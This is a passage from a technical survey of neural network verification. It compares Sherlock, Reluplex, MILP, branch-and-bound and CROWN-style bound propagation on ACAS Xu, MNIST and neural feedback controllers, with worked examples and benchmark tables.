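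The eight queries are also all satisfiable, so they don't test how quickly a verifier can prove that no suitable input exists. Such proofs can take much longer. Property 1 of the main ACAS Xu study also limits a single output, but there the limit holds, and Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs. It took under ten seconds for seven of the eight satisfiable queries. The input regions and thresholds may also have differed, and the paper does not list the constants c.

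### Random networks

In their first paper, Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex on randomly generated networks. They chose 14 combinations of size and density and generated 100 networks for each. A weight was non-zero with a fixed probability, and non-zero weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1. Every input ranged from −1 to 1, and each tool had 20 minutes per network. These are nine of the 14 settings:

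| Inputs | Hidden layers × units | Non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 100 | 66 |
| 4 | 5 × 10 | 50% | 100 | 53 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 99 | 86 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Over all 14 settings, Sherlock solved 953 of the 1,400 networks and Reluplex 337.

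Dutta and colleagues gave Reluplex and Sherlock slightly different tasks. They used Reluplex to find each range by bisection, which takes many queries, but only to within 0.01, while Sherlock had to get within 0.001. The looser tolerance saves bisection three or four queries at each end of the range.

The third row raises a more serious doubt, because Reluplex solved only 3 of the 100 networks, which should have been the easiest of all. Each path from an input to the output crosses nine weights, and the probability that all nine are non-zero is 0.05⁹. With 5 × 10⁸ paths per network, the expected number of paths with no zero weights is about 0.001. Nearly all of these networks must therefore give the same output for every input. Sherlock took a hundredth of a second on average, and Reluplex took less than two seconds on each of the three it solved.

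The other 97 were probably not too difficult. Dutta and colleagues mention that many Reluplex runs stopped early with an error, but they don't count errors separately from timeouts. The comparison therefore measures the reliability of a research prototype at least as much as the speed of its algorithm.

Reluplex solved 12 networks in the fourth row. These included 8 of the 36 that Sherlock failed to solve, but only 4 of the 64 that Sherlock solved. Together, the two tools solved 72. In the other rows, Reluplex solved only two networks that Sherlock did not, each in a different setting.

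The average times in the study can mislead because they cover only the networks that a tool finished. Sherlock solved fewer of the denser networks with eight layers of ten units, yet its average time fell from 167 seconds at 80% non-zero weights to 51 seconds at 95%, because the hardest networks were left out of the average.

### Networks trained on functions of two inputs

Results on networks with random weights may not carry over to trained networks, and both of Dutta and colleagues' papers also include networks trained to imitate known functions of two inputs. In the 2017 paper, Reluplex again had to find the range by bisection, with a limit of one hour. In the 2018 paper, it only had to check that the range computed by Sherlock was valid. The networks with one hidden layer have the same sizes in both papers, so we can roughly estimate how much time bisection added.

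| Hidden units | Reluplex with bisection, 2017 | Reluplex checking one range, 2018 | Sherlock, 2018 | MILP solver alone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 min 55 s | 9 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 200 | 13 min 58 s | 1 min 50 s | 0.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 500 | over 1 h | 15 min 59 s | 2.0 s | 2.9 s |
| 500 | over 1 h | 12 min 25 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s |
| 1,000 | over 1 h | 1 h 6 min | 1 min 20 s | 36 s |

The last two columns are for a single processor core. If the networks are the same or similar, Reluplex ran about 8 to 13 times faster without bisection. Part of the speedup may come from the different machine (a laptop in 2017, a server in 2018) and from the looser tolerance, which rose to 0.05 and left more room between the true range and the range to be checked.

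Bisection explains only part of the gap. Even with only one range to check, Reluplex took 30 to 3,700 times as long as the MILP solver alone. Sherlock beat Reluplex on these problems because it used Gurobi. Local search contributed little, since the fourth column shows that the solver was faster without it on four of the five networks.

The 2017 paper took Sherlock somewhat further, to a trained network with six layers of 250 units, and computed the range in just under ten minutes on a laptop. Yet Sherlock had failed on all 100 random networks with 250 units and half of their weights non-zero. The random networks had ten inputs instead of two, so training is not the only difference, but the number of units alone is clearly a poor predictor of whether Sherlock will succeed.

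### What local search added

In the 2018 paper, Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex and with Gurobi maximising and minimising the same MILP directly. They used 16 networks with two to four inputs and between 100 and 6,845 units. Five are the function networks in the table above. The rest come from control problems, and were built by chaining copies of a controller network and a network that models the controlled machine.

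Reluplex confirmed Sherlock's range on six of the 16 networks and stopped with an internal error on the other ten. Five of the six were the function networks. The sixth had four inputs and 731 units, and Reluplex took an hour and 35 minutes on it, while the other methods took a few seconds. The ten failures included all of the large networks, so the paper contains no evidence of how Reluplex's algorithm would have scaled to them.

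The comparison with plain Gurobi is more informative because both approaches used the same solver and encoding. The table lists the six largest networks, with times given as processor time summed over all cores.

| Units | Hidden layers | Sherlock, 1 core | MILP alone, 1 core | Sherlock, 23 cores | MILP alone, 23 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,527 | 9 | 56 s | 2 min 11 s | 5 min 44 s | 55 min |
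| 2,292 | 14 | 8 min | 1 h 1 min | 24 min | 3 h 46 min |
| 2,340 | 26 | 17 min | 19 min | 50 min | 1 h 26 min |
| 3,057 | 19 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min | 4 h 10 min | 61 h 8 min |
| 3,822 | 24 | 5 h 57 min | timeout | 72 h 39 min | 111 h 35 min |
| 6,845 | 127 | 3 min 27 s | timeout | 2 min 51 s | timeout |

On the networks where both approaches finished on one core, local search made the computation between 1.1 and 13 times faster. The gain was smallest on the network with 2,340 units, the one where Sherlock explored more nodes than the plain solver. Dutta and colleagues report only one running time per network, and a MILP solver's running time can vary widely because of small, arbitrary differences in its search. A 10% difference is therefore not evidence that local search helped, though a 13-fold difference is hard to attribute to chance.

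Sherlock analyzed the largest network in one of its fastest times because its first local search reached the maximum, which left almost nothing to search. The plain solver had the same LP relaxation, so it must have either lacked a good enough solution or spent its time closing the last 0.05 of the gap.

Extra cores helped less than one might expect. Sherlock used 72 hours and 39 minutes of processor time on the network with 3,822 units. Even with all 23 cores fully busy, that took over three hours, compared with six hours on a single core.

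The baseline was also weaker than the best MILP available because it used one M for all units instead of the separate bounds used by Tjeng and colleagues. Better bounds would leave local search fewer nodes to eliminate, and neither of Dutta and colleagues' papers tests whether local search would still save time with them.

### The same solvers on other networks

Bunel and colleagues ran a fairer test of Reluplex against MILP in 2020. They were promoting methods of their own but had no particular stake in which of these two older approaches won. They ran each method on a single core and counted a counterexample only if it was genuine. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, the free LP solver they came with, while the other methods used Gurobi, which is potentially faster. The MILP version used separate bounds for each unit, computed by solving LPs.

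Reluplex solved 79% of 188 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, and did better than Planet and the MILP. Katz and colleagues' ranking therefore held on their own networks, even though Gurobi now had a much better encoding and Reluplex had the weaker LP solver.

Both were slower than a method that splits the input set, which Bunel and colleagues call BaBSB. For each of the five inputs, it quickly estimates how much halving that input's range would improve the bound. It then halves the range with the largest estimated improvement and recomputes every unit's bounds with LPs. BaBSB solved 98% of the queries within an hour, and it matched Reluplex's 79% in about a hundredth of the time.

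This method works slowly on each subproblem and makes up for it by needing few of them. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu queries, Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per node of the search tree:

| Method | Time per node |
|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1.81 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| MILP | 0.017 s |
| Planet | 0.0015 s |

Bunel and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gain came from tighter bounds. They built a variant that splits units and relaxes ReLUs in the same way as Planet, but recomputes all the bounds after every split. It solved far more queries than Planet. However, the variant also used Gurobi where Planet used GLPK, so tighter bounds may not explain all of the improvement.

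The ranking reversed on image classifiers. Bunel and colleagues trained a small robust MNIST network with 1,226 activation units and tested whether limited changes to the pixels could alter the predicted digit. They selected the queries that the MILP could solve within 100 seconds. With the same limit, Reluplex and Planet solved none of these, and BaBSB solved only a few. BaBSB was slow because it estimates the effect of every possible split, and each image has 784 pixels.

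Using only queries that the MILP had solved favours the MILP, because it excludes any that only Reluplex could solve. But if the two had been similarly strong, Reluplex would have solved at least some of the remaining queries.

Another method from the same work, BaBSR, scores every undecided ReLU in one backward pass and splits the one with the highest score. It uses quickly computed bounds for the units and solves only one LP per subproblem. BaBSR was faster than the MILP on the easier queries about this network and slightly worse on the hardest. It did better throughout on a larger version with 4,804 units. Bunel and colleagues suggest that its scores become less accurate deep in the search tree, which it rarely reached on the larger network because each LP took over five seconds.

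The MILP did best on a set of 81 artificial networks called TwinStream. Each contains two identical copies of a small random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, so the final output always equals that constant. Proving that the output is positive requires showing that the copies cancel. Halving the input ranges, as BaBSB does, is a poor way to show this, because a relaxation that treats the copies separately can combine a high value from one with a low value from the other, and the resulting error stops mattering only once the input region is very small. BaBSB was among the worst methods here. Reluplex reported violations in several of these networks, although none exist.

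### Exact output sets for ACAS Xu

Computing the whole set of reachable outputs is also practical when the network has few inputs. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) cuts the input polyhedron into pieces on which the network is affine. The method goes through the units one by one and evaluates each unit's pre-activation at the corners of every piece. If the pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others, the method cuts the piece in two along the surface where it is 0.

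In the running example, the single input piece is [−1, 1]. The first pre-activation is −1 at one end and 1 at the other, so the method cuts the interval at 0. The second unit requires no further cut. The outputs range from 0 to 1 on one piece and from 0 to 2 on the other, so the exact range is [0, 2]. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs, the method returns only the two edges of the unit square that the network can reach, while computing a separate range for each output would give the whole square.

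Yang and colleagues report that their method is significantly more efficient than Reluplex, Marabou and the exact tool NNV on ACAS Xu and other benchmarks. Earlier exact methods had to solve an LP to check whether a unit cuts a piece, or repeatedly convert between a polyhedron's corners and its inequalities. Yang's method avoids both by storing a face lattice, a record of all the corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces of a piece and of which contains which. When it cuts a piece, it derives the new faces from this record.

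The record of faces limits the method to networks with few inputs. A box in five dimensions has 243 faces, counting the box itself, but a box in 784 dimensions has 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴. The number of pieces, which equals the number of affine regions within the input set, also limits the method.

Bounding the differences between a network's outputs with a MILP is enough for most of the ACAS Xu properties. Yang and colleagues object that range estimation by MILP fails for networks with several outputs because it returns a box, meaning a separate range for each output, but this objection does not apply when the MILP bounds the differences.

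### Why the verdicts on MILP differed

The bounds are part of the explanation. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi no bounds, while Reluplex kept deriving new ones as it ran. In an appendix, Bunel and colleagues compared several versions of the MILP on the ACAS Xu queries. Gurobi became much slower when they replaced the LP bounds with bounds from interval arithmetic, and somewhat slower when they used the same constant in both directions. They did not test Katz and colleagues' exact encoding, which must have been worse because it set M close to infinity and included an unnecessary extra term.

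But bounds cannot be the whole explanation. The MILP trailed Reluplex on ACAS Xu even with the best bounds that Bunel and colleagues gave it. Dutta and colleagues' MILP did well even though they took their M from interval arithmetic, the method that came last in the appendix. Their networks must have been easier for a MILP solver in some other way.

The number of inputs is a likely reason. Dutta and colleagues' trained networks had two to four inputs in these comparisons, and the ACAS Xu networks have five. Bunel and colleagues varied one property at a time in a set of 27 small networks, and almost every method slowed down as the number of inputs or units per layer increased. But 27 networks is a small sample, and the MNIST results show that a MILP can handle hundreds of inputs when each may change only a little. No one ran an experiment that separates the effect of the number of inputs from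 the effects of the input region's size and how the networks were trained.

The margin of the query also matters. In the same 27 networks, properties that were true or false by a wide margin were easy, and those close to the limit were hard. Sherlock's final proof always has a small margin, because it concerns a threshold only δ above the best known output. That should have made Dutta and colleagues' problems harder for MILP, so their good results are more surprising.

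The ranking can also depend on whether a query is satisfiable, meaning that a violation exists. Planet proved some of the ACAS Xu properties that hold but found none of the violations. The effect of giving Gurobi only satisfiable queries remains untested. Bunel and colleagues found, however, that how a query is posed can affect the answer. On 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions, many of them very close to the limit, versions of the MILP that only looked for a solution sometimes returned false counterexamples, because the large constants in the encoding allowed rounding errors. Telling Gurobi to minimise the output, and to stop only at a negative value, removed the problem.

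Software faults explain much of Reluplex's poor results in Dutta and colleagues' experiments. It ran without errors on ACAS Xu for its developers and for Bunel and colleagues, but failed on random networks, the chained control networks and TwinStream. Reluplex looks like a prototype that worked well on the networks it was built for and had been tested little on others, though none of these papers identifies the cause of the faults.

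Running Sherlock on the ACAS Xu queries would have been the most direct test. Dutta and colleagues knew their results contradicted those of Katz and colleagues, and pointed out that the two teams had studied different problems. They wrote that the ACAS Xu scenarios were not publicly available at the time, although Katz and colleagues had announced that their implementation and experiments were online. Bunel and colleagues later used the ACAS Xu networks but did not include Sherlock.

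## What can be proved about controllers and classifiers from output ranges?

A controller network reads the state of a machine and computes a command, so its output range contains every command the machine can receive. In 2017, Dutta and colleagues computed this range for a system with three state variables:

ẋ = z³ − y, ẏ = z, ż = u.

A dot marks a rate of change over time, and u is the command. The system was first controlled by model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the near future and picks the best command. A network with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units was then trained to imitate this controller. For all states with x, y and z between −0.5 and 0.5, Sherlock bounded the network's command within [−2.68772, 3.00263].

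### What a bound on the command proves

If the motor accepts commands up to 3.1 in either direction, this range proves that the network's commands stay within the motor's limits everywhere in the cube. The range can also prove a fault. Sherlock ran with δ = 0.001, so the true maximum is at least 3.00163. If the motor's limit were 3, the network would exceed it for at least one state in the cube.

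Since ż = u, the range also limits the change in z to at most about 0.3 in a tenth of a time unit while the state stays in the cube. But the range doesn't show that the commands push in the right direction. Flipping the signs of the output layer gives the range [−3.00263, 2.68772], which the same motor can also produce, although every command now pushes the wrong way.

The bound limits the network's commands only inside the cube, and no controller can keep every state there. When y = 0.5 and z is positive, y rises above 0.5 whatever u is, because ẏ = z. Proving that the system settles down therefore requires following the state through time.

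### Joining the controller to a model of the machine

In 2018, Dutta and colleagues did this with a second network that imitates the plant, the machine being controlled. The plant network takes the current state and the command, and predicts the next state. With N_f for the plant network and N_h for the controller, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = N_f(xₖ, N_h(xₖ)).

Chaining copies of this step gives one long feedforward network that maps the initial state to the state some steps later. The state has to bypass each copy of the controller unchanged, which ReLUs can do because v = max(v, 0) − max(−v, 0). The output ranges of the long network form a box containing all the states the model can reach after that many steps.

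The example system was ẋ = −x³ + y, ẏ = y³ + z, ż = u. The network modeling the plant had one hidden layer of 300 units. The controller had five hidden layers. The first had 100 units, and the other four kept the command within its limits. The initial states filled the box [0.3, 0.35] × [−0.35, −0.3] × [0.35, 0.4]. Sherlock computed boxes bounding the state at later steps until one lay entirely inside the target, where all three variables are between −0.05 and 0.05. In the model, every initial state therefore leads into the target at that step, but this does not show that the state stays there.

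The guarantee concerns the plant network, and Dutta and colleagues state no bound on how far it departs from the differential equations. They drew simulated trajectories over the boxes, but these check only the trajectories drawn. Suppose the plant network's prediction is off by at most e at each step, and the real closed loop multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. After k steps, the model is off by at most

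e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

For e = 0.001 and L = 0.9, this never exceeds 0.01. For L = 1.1, it reaches 1.16 after 50 steps, more than ten times the width of the target box.

If e were known, one could repair the proof by adding an extra input between −e and e to each predicted variable, so that the MILP covers every model error up to that size. The proof would still not cover what happens between steps. Where the equations are known, one can try to compute e. But a poster by Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, *Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, includes a network that predicts a patient's blood glucose three hours after an insulin dose. There are no exact equations for a human body, so any e would have to come from data and would be uncertain.

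### How boxes accumulate excess

The long network keeps all the relationships between variables, but analyzing it takes more computation as steps are added. In the 2018 example, each step adds at least 400 ReLUs, so 20 steps need at least 8,000. A less computationally demanding method calculates a box after every step and starts the next step from that box. Each box contains some unreachable states, and the next step's calculation includes them as possible starting states.

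If a system starts in the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1 and rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, the true set of states after one step is a square standing on its corner. The smallest axis-aligned box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Computing each step from the previous box multiplies the width by √2 again, so after 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the original square, although no state the system can reach is more than √2 from the origin. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

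Feedback adds a second source of overestimation. In the system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, for example, the controller u = −x/2 halves x at every step. If x lies in [−1, 1], the command u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both ranges are exact, but they omit how u depends on x, and the controller works only because of that dependence. A method that keeps only the ranges has to allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so it computes [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. After ten steps, the true interval is about [−0.001, 0.001] and the computed one is about [−58, 58].

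In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) combined Sherlock's output ranges with Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations. They tried this on TORA, a cart on a spring that a motor steadies by turning a weighted arm. Its controller, a neural network with 300 units, issues one command per time unit. The box of starting states was only 0.01 wide in each direction, but the computed set of reachable states became too large to be useful after two commands.

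### Replacing the controller by a polynomial

They solved this by enclosing the controller's function instead of its range. For the states reachable at the start of a control step, they find a polynomial p and an error interval J such that the network's output always lies in p(x) + J. In the example with u = −x/2, the polynomial p(x) = −x/2 fits exactly, so the next state is x/2 and the set shrinks as it should. With an error of up to e per step, the excess on each side never exceeds 2e.

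Dutta and colleagues find p by running the network on sampled states and fitting a polynomial by least squares. Samples prove nothing about the states in between, so they then have to bound the difference between the network and p everywhere. A MILP can't represent p directly because p isn't linear. The method therefore takes a detour:

1. Cover the input set with small boxes and replace p on each by a linear function. Each box grows from a sample point for as long as interval arithmetic can guarantee that the linear function stays within ε of p.
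2. Encode the network and the linear pieces in one MILP, and use Sherlock to bound the difference between them.
3. Widen the resulting interval by ε on each side to get J.

The encoding of the pieces also avoids the flaw in the 2018 formula for smooth activation functions. Its constant must bound every linear function over the whole input set, including where that function isn't in use.

Flow* then takes p(x) + J as the command and computes the motion until the next one. Because Flow* works directly with the differential equations, the proof requires no learned plant network and also covers the time between commands.

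For a TORA initial set 0.1 wide in each direction, the fitted polynomial was

p = 0.62 + 1.01x₀ + 0.54x₁ − 0.69x₂ − 2.1x₃,

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The certified error was 0.0178. Over this set p varies by about 0.43, while the error interval is 0.036 wide. A plain output range would thus have left the command about twelve times as uncertain.

The method handled ten benchmark systems with two to four state variables and controllers of 56 to 500 units, over 20 to 100 control steps. Nine took between 6.5 and 57 seconds on a laptop, and the tenth, a model of a car, took 18 minutes. Combining Flow* with plain output ranges worked on none of them. The stated goal was to keep every variable between −2 and 2, which can't apply to the car because one of its variables starts at 9.5. A separate test covered a quadrotor with 17 state variables, but only for starting states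 in a box at most 0.01 wide.

Dutta and colleagues report difficulty mainly with large initial sets, and also with systems whose trajectories spread apart before they converge. The function y = 2h₁ + h₂ from the running example shows why large sets are hard. A straight line fits it exactly on [0.2, 0.4], but on [−1, 1], which includes the kink at 0, the best line is off by 0.75 and the best quadratic by 0.19. A larger set of states contains more kinks, so it needs a polynomial of higher degree or a wider J. Splitting the set helps, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables.

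Other researchers developed the idea further. *ReachNN* (2019) also approximates the controller by a simpler function, and *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on polynomial arithmetic.

### What current tools can prove

Developers of such tools compare them each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition without a ranking. The category for neural network controllers began with Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, which Dutta coauthored. In the eighth edition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools, not including Sherlock, on 12 benchmarks, all on the same server. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged all four tools' results repeatable.

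The table gives the time that three of the tools took to prove the required property on seven of the problems.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA stays within [−2, 2] for 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Car reaches its target | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
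| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit | not proved | not proved | not proved |

The TORA and car problems come from the 2019 paper, where TORA took 37 seconds and the car took 18 minutes. Those times aren't directly comparable with the newer ones, because the hardware differs and the TORA problem no longer includes a disturbance. For the car, 98% of the 2019 time was spent on the differential equations, so faster analysis of the network can explain little of the improvement.

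Several proofs depend on splitting the initial set into smaller boxes. JuliaReach used 240 boxes for TORA, and CROWN-Reach used 1,024 for the quadrotor. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only when the initial box was shrunk to a hundredth of its width. Training also affects verification time. CORA took 180 times as long to verify the robot's standard controller as one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

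Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on the spacecraft to its nonlinear speed limit, which rises with the distance to the docking target. The thin margin may matter as much. At the corner of the initial set where the spacecraft is closest and fastest, its speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation exceeds the limit. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities. CORA had a different problem, because its computed set grew uncontrollably over time. Another benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, requires a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking the initial box to 40% of its width in each direction, and no other tool verified it.

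The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller updates its command continuously instead of holding it between samples. The other three tools proved that a single pendulum enters its safe range in time, but immrax found a trajectory under continuous control that does not. A proof therefore has to model when the controller updates its command, as well as the network and the plant.

The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025 to 2026, though JuliaReach became three to four times faster on TORA. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyse larger networks when there is no feedback loop.

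### Proving that a label cannot change

A classifier usually runs once per image, so no excess builds up over time. Dutta and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier in 2017 with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and one output score per digit. They took an image that the network labelled 5 and allowed changes to a block of 5 × 10 pixels in the top left corner. Sherlock computed these ranges:

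| Digit | Range of score | Digit | Range of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0.763] | 5 | [9.62, 13.4] |
| 1 | [0, 0] | 6 | [1.24, 2.25] |
| 2 | [0, 0] | 7 | [0.016, 0.592] |
| 3 | [3.365, 5.71] | 8 | [2.31, 3.5] |
| 4 | [0, 0] | 9 | [3.39, 5.3] |

The score for 5 is always at least 9.62 and no other score exceeds 5.71, so the label stays 5 under every allowed change. The proof can leave out the network's final softmax step because it turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

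On another image, Dutta and colleagues made the network classify a 0 as an 8 by changing pixels in the top right corner. They found this change using only local search.

The proof covers one image and one block of pixels. It doesn't show that the network recognises other ways of writing a 5, and linear inequalities on pixels can hardly describe them all. Dutta and Sankaranarayanan list this as an open problem. They say current methods handle simple specifications, such as input and output ranges, but image classification needs richer ones.

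### Overlapping ranges and score differences

The gap of 3.91 between the two best ranges made the MNIST case easy. Overlapping ranges leave open whether a rival can win. In the running example, let class A have the score 2h₁ + h₂ and compare two possible rivals:

| | Score | Range of score | A's score minus the rival's | Range of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2h₁ + h₂ | [0, 2] | | |
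| Rival B | h₁ + h₂ − 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.8] | h₁ + 0.2 | [0.2, 1.2] |
| Rival C | h₁ + h₂ + 0.2 | [0.2, 1.2] | h₁ − 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.8] |

The ranges of B and C both overlap A's. B can never win because its score is always at least 0.2 below A's, but C wins at x = −0.5, where it scores 0.7 and A scores 0.5. Computing the ranges of the score differences distinguishes the two cases.

The minimum of A − B is at least the minimum of A minus the maximum of B. The two are equal only if the same input minimizes A and maximizes B. Here A is lowest at x = 0 and B is highest at x = ±1, so subtracting the ranges gives a lower bound of −0.8, while the true minimum is 0.2. Similarly, in the MNIST example, the score for 5 may always lead by more than 3.91.

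Differences also take slightly less work: for ten classes, nine minimisations instead of one minimum and nine maxima.

### Advisories inside a control loop

Some controllers are also classifiers. VerticalCAS, another ARCH-COMP benchmark, gives pilots advisories on whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network scores the nine possible next advisories. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that the same advisory has the best score for all reachable states. If two different advisories were possible, a proof would have to follow both.

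In the benchmark, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot is descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report results for a pilot who always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. The three tools run on this version proved the property for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. CORA and CROWN-Reach were also run with a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, and could prove the property only for the slowest initial descent.

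The networks could not have prevented the violations at the two fastest descents. Advisories permit a pull-up of at most a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Descending at 28.5 feet per second, an aircraft that immediately pulls up this hard still loses 37 feet in three seconds, and it has at most 33 feet to spare. At 25.5 feet per second it loses 29.5 feet in two seconds, slightly more than the 29 feet available at the closest starting position. At 22.5 feet per second the same pull-up would keep the aircraft safe, so the outcome depends on which advisory the network gives and how the pilot responds.

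## How do current verifiers combine bounding and search?

Sherlock used a MILP solver for the proof. The verifiers that now lead competitions mostly compute their own bounds instead, and search only where those bounds are too loose. Many of them use linear bound propagation, which needs little more than matrix multiplication. Its best-known form is CROWN, and the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds on it.

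### Lines instead of intervals

Interval arithmetic propagates a lower and an upper bound for each unit forwards through the network. Linear bound propagation passes linear functions backwards from the output to the inputs and computes numerical bounds only at the end, so it keeps more of the relationships between units. It is exact for compositions of linear functions, as Boetius, Bassan and colleagues note in *Verified SHAP* (2026), so all its error comes from the activation functions.

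Each unstable unit gets one line above its ReLU and one below. If the pre-activation a lies between l and u, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). The lower line is z ≥ αa, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. To bound y from above in the running example, CROWN proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output in terms of the last hidden layer: y = 2h₁ + h₂.
2. Replace each unit by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if it is negative. Both pre-activations lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. This gives y ≤ 1.5 + 0.5x.
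3. If the result still contains units from earlier layers, repeat step 2 for them.
4. Insert the inputs that make the result largest. Here x = 1, so y ≤ 2.

For the lower bound, h₁ ≥ α₁x and h₂ ≥ −α₂x, so y ≥ (2α₁ − α₂)x. Setting both slopes to 0 gives y ≥ 0, while setting both to 1 gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. With both slopes at 0, CROWN computes the exact range, [0, 2], without any search. Interval arithmetic gave [0, 3].

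The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first bound every hidden pre-activation in the same way, one layer after another. Computing these intermediate bounds takes most of the time. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the total time for κ layers of at most n units as order n³κ², compared with n²κ for running the network once.

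### Why deeper networks leave a gap

The bound y ≤ 2 was exact because the upper lines touch both ReLUs at x = 1, where y is largest. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the lines lie above the ReLUs. At x = 0 they allow h₁ = h₂ = 0.5, although both units output 0 there. If the network has a second layer, this error can make its bound loose.

Suppose the second layer passes h₁ on and also computes g = max(h₁ − h₂, 0), and the output is v = h₁ − g. For positive x, h₂ = 0, so g = h₁. For negative x, h₁ and g are both 0. So v is 0 at every input.

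Linear bound propagation can't show this. Since g has a negative coefficient in v, it gets the lower line g ≥ α(h₁ − h₂), which leads to

v ≤ (1 − α)h₁ + αh₂ ≤ 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x.

The best slope, α = ½, gives v ≤ 0.5. Each later layer takes such impossible combinations as input, so the excess can grow with depth. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each unit separately.

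### What α,β-CROWN adds

The developers of α,β-CROWN describe their tool in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Plain CROWN sets these slopes by a simple rule, while α,β-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent on the bound, much as training improves a network's weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early can loosen the bound but can't make it wrong. If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as an LP over all the triangles, without an LP solver. A graphics processor (GPU) can do these calculations for many units and subproblems at once.

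The β handles splits. Suppose the search has split the first unit of the running example and is examining the branch where it is active. Then h₁ = x, and with α₂ = 0 the lower bound is y ≥ 2x. Over [−1, 1] this guarantees only y ≥ −2, because the worst input, x = −1, lies outside the branch. Within the branch x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid:

y ≥ 2x − βx.

With β = 2, the right-hand side is 0, so y ≥ 0 throughout the branch. Each split adds one such multiplier, and α,β-CROWN optimises the multipliers together with the slopes.

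It can use cutting planes in the same way. In the two-layer example, h₁ ≤ g holds at every input, and adding this inequality gives v ≤ 0 without a split. A component called GCP-CROWN lets bound propagation use such inequalities. Another, BICCOS, infers new inequalities from subproblems the search has already settled, similar to clause learning in SAT solvers.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can still use a MILP. It computes tight limits on every pre-activation with optimised bound propagation, then uses them to build the MILP. Tjeng and colleagues obtained such limits by solving LPs.

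### Attacks find witnesses, bounds certify

Sherlock's division of labour survives in α,β-CROWN, but different methods now do most of the work:

| Task | Sherlock (2018) | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Find a witness | Local search with one LP per region | Adversarial attack |
| Bound a subproblem | LP relaxation with a single M | Bound propagation with optimised slopes |
| Split undecided cases | Branch and cut in a MILP solver | Its own branch and bound, or a MILP for smaller networks |
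| Result | Range to within δ | Yes or no for a given property |

An adversarial attack is a local search for an input that violates the property. A common version, projected gradient descent, takes the same kind of steps as the gradient searches of Tong, Zhu and colleagues. α,β-CROWN first runs an attack, then tries bound propagation without splitting, and begins branch and bound only if both fail, as Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Unlike Sherlock, α,β-CROWN can stop at the first violating input it finds, because the property is fixed.

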